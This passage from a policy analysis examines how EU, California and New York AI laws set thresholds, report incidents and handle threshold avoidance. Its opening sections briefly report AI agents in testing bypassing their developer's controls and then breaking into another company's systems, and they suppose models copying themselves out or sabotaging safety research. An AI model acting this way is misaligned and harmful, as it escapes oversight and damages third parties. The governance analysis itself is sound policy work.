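A better argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of those models as well as their use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models, so the Commission could ask whether their risk assessments covered what might happen during tests. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. But the companies could reply that a duty for one model does not extend to a different, unreleased one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had played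 a smaller part in the attack. The exclusion for work before release is harder to invoke for any model already on the EU market at the time.

If the exemption covers both incidents, the same break-in would have different legal consequences depending on whether it happened the day before a model's release or the day after. That difference would be hard to justify by the harm to the victim. The exemption exists because researchers need room to try things that may not work, but a university laboratory testing a small model is much less likely to cause a break-in than a developer testing its strongest one.

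### OpenAI's request to change SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes. The company wants the law to cover frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

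OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would no longer require injury or even a successful attack. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, but the events of late May probably would not, because the agents had by then bypassed only OpenAI's own controls. A state authority would therefore still have missed the warning that came about six weeks before the attack.

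The proposal also leaves out a model that copies itself to another computer without stealing anything, or one that sabotages its developer's safety research. Such a narrow definition is easier to comply with and produces fewer false alarms, but it closely fits the incident that has just happened. If lawmakers add one clause after each incident, the law won't cover a new kind of incident until after it has happened.

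### How past harm can widen the law's scope

Past harm also plays a role in deciding which uses of AI count as high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III lists these uses under eight headings, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use without new legislation if it falls under one of the headings and poses at least as much risk as those already listed.

Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider how far the use of a system "has already caused harm" or given rise to significant concerns about such harm, as quoted in *Article 7 amendments to Annex III*. The Commission must also consider the potential extent of the harm, including how many people it could affect, and how widely people use the system or are likely to use it. The article therefore combines realised harm with potential reach, without making either a necessary condition for listing. The Commission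 can list a new use that has harmed no one if the danger is great enough, and it doesn't have to list every use that has caused minor harm.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the first review of the list. Staff screened 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU laws. Staff looked more closely at about 30%, or some 1,140 incidents, and roughly a third of those concerned the headings in Annex III.

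The Commission added nothing to Annex III as a result. It decided to keep watching several areas, including political disinformation, companion chatbots and AI used to collect debts. It also identified a possible gap in the Act's list of banned practices, which did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

The screening gave less weight to potential harm than Article 7(2) does. The Commission set aside incidents that presented only hypothetical risks and had caused no harm by the time they were reported, though it could still learn of such risks through its consultations with governments and the public. The database also relies mostly on news reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot that says something shocking than an algorithm that quietly rejects qualified job applicants. The Commission acknowledged that its information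 was neither complete nor fully verified.

For general-purpose models, past harm has no comparable role. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designating a model, and none is a record of incidents. An incident would be good evidence for an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but a small model that has broken into a hospital's network does not enter the systemic-risk category for that reason alone.

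### Who notices an incident and who can trace it

A duty to report incidents works only if the company notices them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than by automated monitoring. Even when somebody notices an incident, the information may not reach those who have to act on it, as happened at OpenAI. This also makes deadlines uncertain. If a company "becomes aware" of an incident when any employee sees it, the reporting period may start weeks earlier than if a manager must first understand what it means.

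Companies may also hide incidents they know about. Suppose a developer expects a $1 million penalty for hiding an incident and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will find out. The expected penalty is $200,000, which could be less than the cost of bad publicity. Regulators who judge companies by the number of incidents they report may also penalise the careful ones. A developer that has 50 incidents and reports the 40 it detects will look worse than one that has 100 and reports the 30 it detects.

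Harm can also be hard to trace to a model. Hugging Face knew someone had broken into its systems, but several days passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes the reverse case, in which a developer sees its model help someone with a dangerous weapon but cannot see whether any harm follows. The developer has no confirmed harm to report, and any eventual victims cannot know which model was involved. A trigger that requires both harm and a link to a model can therefore fail even when one party knows about the harm and another knows about the model's involvement.

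Changing the law takes even longer. The Commission published its review of Annex III in May 2026, a year after the last of the incidents it covered and more than two years after the first. Models had changed a great deal in the meantime.

### Near misses

For rare disasters, the absence of harm is weak evidence of safety. If each model independently has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that $n$ models cause none is

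$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 3% and $n$ = 100, this is about 5%. A hundred models without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a risk of almost 3% each. In an earlier example, a $5 million assessment that would avert half the harm from a $1 billion catastrophe was worth its cost if more than 1% of models would otherwise cause one. Ruling out a risk of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 models without a catastrophe. If a law applies only after harm occurs, regulators may wait a long time for useful evidence, which then comes from a catastrophe that has already happened.

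Near misses are more common than incidents that cause harm, so regulators can learn from them sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that other dangerous industries collect them systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, now includes coverage of near misses in its criteria for incident reporting.

It is hard to decide which near misses matter. An agent that tries to open a blocked website has technically tested its limits, and large developers may see this thousands of times a day. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* suggests acting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. These conditions suit emergencies, but they would probably not have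 covered the events of late May, which looked like a minor technical problem at the time.

The GDPR's rules on breaches suggest a simpler approach. A developer could record every case in which a model got around its controls, report those that gave the model access to the internet or to other people's systems, and warn outsiders who might be at risk. An authority would then have learned of the late-May events without anyone having to predict the attack on Hugging Face. Europe is considering requiring fewer breach reports because it has so many data controllers. There are only a few frontier developers, so an authority could read more of their reports.

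## How companies can avoid a threshold and how laws respond

A company can stay outside a law by making its product less dangerous or by gaming the law, which means changing only what the law measures. A developer that finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations has not gamed a compute threshold, because it would have wanted the method even without the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, took fewer than 10^26 operations, but the company has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models.

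Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is gaming a threshold or making ordinary progress, because training a model with less computation also saves money. The company is gaming the threshold if it would have chosen differently without the law. Economists can rarely determine this for a single company, but they can for a large group, by counting how many companies stop just short of a legal threshold.

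### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. For example, it then needs a works council and must follow a more expensive procedure for large redundancies. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure how firms responded.

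Small firms greatly outnumber large ones, and without a legal threshold the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, roughly according to

$$N(n) = A\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $N(n)$ is the number of firms with $n$ employees, and $A$ and $\beta$ are constants that researchers estimate from the data. In an invented example with $\beta$ = 1.8, a country with 300 firms of 49 employees should have about 289 firms of 50. If the real numbers are 420 and 150, then 120 more firms than expected have stopped just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching. Technology and demand do not change abruptly between the 49th and the 50th employee, so the law is the likely cause.

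The French data show this pattern, with unusually many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees who earn €40,000 each, that is €46,000 a year. If the 50th employee would add only €10,000 to profits, the firm does better by stopping at 49. A firm that needs 200 employees would lose far more by shrinking to 49, so it pays the extra cost. Avoidance is therefore most likely among firms close to the threshold.

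The researchers estimate the total cost to France at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lose the most, and small firms gain. These estimates depend much more on the economic model than the evidence of bunching does, and they do not show whether the protection for workers is worth its cost.

Bunching also cannot show whether an individual firm stopped hiring, used agency workers or reported the wrong number. This matters for a safety law because a company that stays small may create less risk, while misreporting its size does not reduce the risk.

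Nobody could repeat the study for AI developers, because there are too few models. If six models were close to a compute threshold and each were equally likely to fall on either side, at least five would be below it 11% of the time, so finding five below it would be only weak evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold. Outsiders also have only rough estimates of most models' training compute.

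The incentives to avoid a threshold also differ. The French cost rises with every employee, while a safety framework costs much the same for a developer of any size. A company that spends $140 million on a training run is unlikely to weaken its model to avoid a $5 million assessment. Heavier duties could change this. The November 2026 recommendations announced by the Governor of California would let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If those powers applied only above a threshold, developers would have a much stronger reason to stay below it.

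The evidence that companies avoid data protection and AI rules is uneven:

| What a company could do | Evidence so far | Legal response |
|---|---|---|
| Describe its data processing as low-risk | Authorities have rejected such descriptions, but motives are unclear | Written reasons and review by the authority |
| Choose a favourable count of users | Companies have argued for lower counts in court | The regulator can use other data |
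| Avoid tests that might reveal a danger | Predicted | Compulsory or independent testing |
| Divide its activities between companies | Predicted for AI | Adding up affiliates' revenue |
| Leave some training out of the total | Predicted | Counting later training |
| Derive a small model from a large one | Common, but with good commercial reasons | Covering derived models, or designating them individually |
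| Keep revenue below the threshold | Only a theoretical possibility | Adding up affiliates' revenue |

### Favourable descriptions and counts

Under the GDPR, an organisation can avoid an impact assessment by describing its processing as low-risk. Discord considered an assessment unnecessary, and the school board in Skellefteå found no high risk in face recognition. The authorities disagreed with both, but neither case shows whether the organisation misjudged the risk or deliberately understated it. Written reasons make it easier for an authority to challenge a self-serving description, but only after the authority has asked to see them.

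Companies dispute user numbers more openly. Zalando argued in court for a count of 30 million visitors instead of 83 million. Meta's limit on Marketplace advertisements, which disrupted the Commission's test for business users, is the closest example of a company changing what the law measures, but such a limit can also have ordinary commercial reasons. The DSA lets the Commission use other information, so a company gains less from a favourable count.

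*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) predicts that a capability trigger would give developers an incentive not to investigate or disclose dangerous properties, because those properties would bring them under the law. Lawmakers could respond by requiring tests from every developer that meets a simpler condition, such as a compute threshold, so that failing to test would itself break the law.

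### Dividing the work, the training or the revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a developer that spreads its research spending over several companies so that none of them exceeds a threshold. They think such attempts would be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier. To deal with similar arrangements, labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one integrated enterprise, and banking rules look at who controls a company.

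California and New York use control to decide which companies' revenue counts towards a developer's total. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. Affiliates include its parent, its subsidiaries and any company with the same controlling owner. A research subsidiary with no sales therefore counts as large if its parent sells $2 billion of software a year. An investor with a 30% stake might not count as an affiliate if it does not control the company.

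New York will also make ownership easier to trace when its amended law takes effect in January 2027. Large frontier developers must file a statement, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. The regulator will publish a list of those that have filed, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Outsiders will then be able to see if an obvious developer is missing, which they cannot do where companies decide privately that a law does not cover them.

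Training is harder to add up across companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. New York counts the original training and later modifications together, so the finished model exceeds 10^26. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company did so alone. The law treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, which would cover a coordinated scheme. If the companies were independent, a regulator could still argue that the original training counts towards the second company's total, but the wording is unclear.

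Counting later training toward the threshold works better against a single developer that divides training into stages. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that training after the initial run took 10% to 20% of the total. If the initial run took 9 × 10^25 operations and later training made up 20% of the total, the total would be about 1.13 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

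Other parts of the calculation are also open to argument. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. A run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations that repeats a tenth of its work comes to 1.045 × 10^26, above the threshold, if the repeated work counts, and stays below it otherwise. It is also unclear how to count experiments that failed to improve the model, or learning that continues after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers near a threshold to exploit these uncertainties, and regulators to respond with audits that take a lot of effort without improving safety. Published counting rules would settle many of these arguments in advance, but regulators would have to revise them as training methods changed.

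Companies would rarely benefit from deliberately keeping revenue below $500 million. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year, a company would give up at most $5 million in profit to avoid them, so only companies just above the threshold would consider it. Timing can delay the duties for longer, even when a company isn't trying to avoid them, because both states use revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose sales jump from $400 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2029.

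### Smaller models derived from larger ones

New York's original law covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At the illustrative price of $140 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The law would therefore have covered some distilled models that used less than a twenty-fifth of the 10^26 operations required for an ordinary model to be covered.

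New York dropped this rule in March 2026. The change mostly helped companies that could already train a frontier model and distil smaller ones from it. It did little for start-ups because the original law, as Cooley explains, applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation.

Small models are popular regardless of regulation because customers want cheap, fast answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think neither OpenAI's o1-mini nor its o3-mini is likely to have exceeded 10^26 operations, yet o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming. This is not evidence that OpenAI was avoiding a compute threshold, since it released both models before any American state had set one in law for frontier models.

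The missing rule matters less for two other ways to make models smaller that Maldonado mentions, quantization (storing a model's parameters less precisely) and pruning (removing some of them). Both modify an existing model, so the American laws would probably still count its original training. A distilled model, however, can be a new model whose training total starts from zero. Restoring New York's rule would fix this for large developers, but regulators would need training records to apply it, because they cannot reliably tell from a finished model which outputs it learnt from.

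### Designation below the compute threshold

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, so the EU does not need a special rule for distilled models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include training compute, the number of parameters, the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. A developer that reduced its reported compute would change only one of these factors.

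The Commission also does not have to prove that anyone tried to avoid the threshold. It can designate either a model that needs little computation because of a new method or one whose developer left part of the training out of its figures. This is sensible for a safety law, because the model's danger to the public does not depend on the developer's motives.

But the Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it. A developer whose model is really below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, and the extra duties start only after designation. By then the developer may have published the weights. Designation is also less predictable than a numerical threshold, although a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

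### Duties that continue after a company falls below a threshold

A company could also cross a threshold and then move back below it. The DSA discourages this by requiring a full year below the threshold before the associated obligations end, so a quiet summer or a deliberate pause in marketing is not enough.

A model's training compute cannot fall after training. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a guide for developers, concludes that a frontier developer keeps its duties for a model even if its later compute use drops below the threshold. The statute supports this reading because it covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. However, a developer whose revenue fell below $500 million for a calendar year would no longer count as large and could stop maintaining its safety framework, even if millions of people still used its models. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the duty in force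 for two or three years after revenue falls.

### Checking the reported figures

Even a well-designed threshold depends on honest reporting. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the British government's voluntary approach all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none established an independent technical way to verify them. Developers could therefore report false figures, though this does not show that any have.

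Cloud companies already have useful evidence in their billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records do not cover chips that a developer owns, and no single cloud company can see what a customer does with its competitors. Software can also recognise AI training from signals such as power consumption. Ansari reports 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested this against customers who try to hide what they are doing. Even at that accuracy, if 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training, the software will correctly flag 19 of them but wrongly flag 49 other jobs. The software could help a regulator decide where to look, but could not prove a violation.

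Meters built into the chips would give stronger evidence. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Until then, a legal power to inspect training and billing records is more useful.

New York weakened its checks in March 2026 by dropping a yearly audit by an independent company and cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Cooley reports. California is moving towards stronger checks. Two recent laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up both a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor of California's recommendations would make independent verification compulsory. An auditor who tests a model for danger will not necessarily check its training compute or the company's revenue, so the rules would have to require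 auditors to check those figures too.

### Who can change the threshold

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as efficiency improves, even if no company tries to avoid it, so the power to change it matters too. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a measure adopted under a power in the original law. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for making one automatically. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26.

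SB 53 requires only a yearly review of three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The public could send comments until 1 June 2026.

The first report is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of August 2026. The Governor's November recommendations came from the Government Operations Agency and are separate from this review. The announcement did not propose a new number for the compute threshold.

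An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who the law covers, but lawmakers replaced this power with recommendations to the Legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis. If the Legislature acts on the January report during 2027, the change will normally take effect in January 2028, after another year of efficiency gains. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the law and, from January 2028, can recommend changes, but the compute threshold is in the statute.

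The EU's method is faster, and a number that can change within months is harder for developers to plan around. But the Commission could also weaken the threshold under pressure from industry, without a vote by lawmakers. A US federal agency with a similar power would face more legal risk. American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to authorise major policies explicitly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses both developments. Maldonado's proposal to have a federal agency define frontier models would therefore need precise wording from Congress.

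### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many of these problems arise because the law has to decide which models count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply most duties to companies rather than to individual models. Their illustrative wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay that California's revenue test causes.

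Such a trigger would very probably cover Anthropic because of its spending on computing, however few operations it used to train each model. A company could not avoid the trigger by distilling a model or arguing about a failed training run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as a large one, even if none exceeds a threshold. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail. By contrast, a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each drug.

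Duties would also be easier to define. A law that requires a report on each new model has to specify when an updated model counts as new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and make an extra report before a decision that substantially increases the risk.

SB 53 already imposes some company-level duties, such as maintaining a safety framework, on developers with at least one frontier model and enough revenue. But the framework has to cover only their frontier models. California could keep its present trigger and require large developers to cover all their advanced models, which would close much of the gap without bringing more companies under the law.

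A spending threshold would require a company's accountants to separate AI research from ordinary product development, and they could classify borderline costs so that the company stays below the threshold. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several indicators of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 AI staff. A company would struggle to stay below all of these, but each one adds a definition that companies can dispute.

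The more serious objection is that a small company, or one far behind the frontier, may eventually be able to build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating only the largest companies would then be inadequate, and admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on who may possess capable models would threaten personal liberty. Regulators with a power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, could cover some of these cases if they found the model before its developer released the weights.
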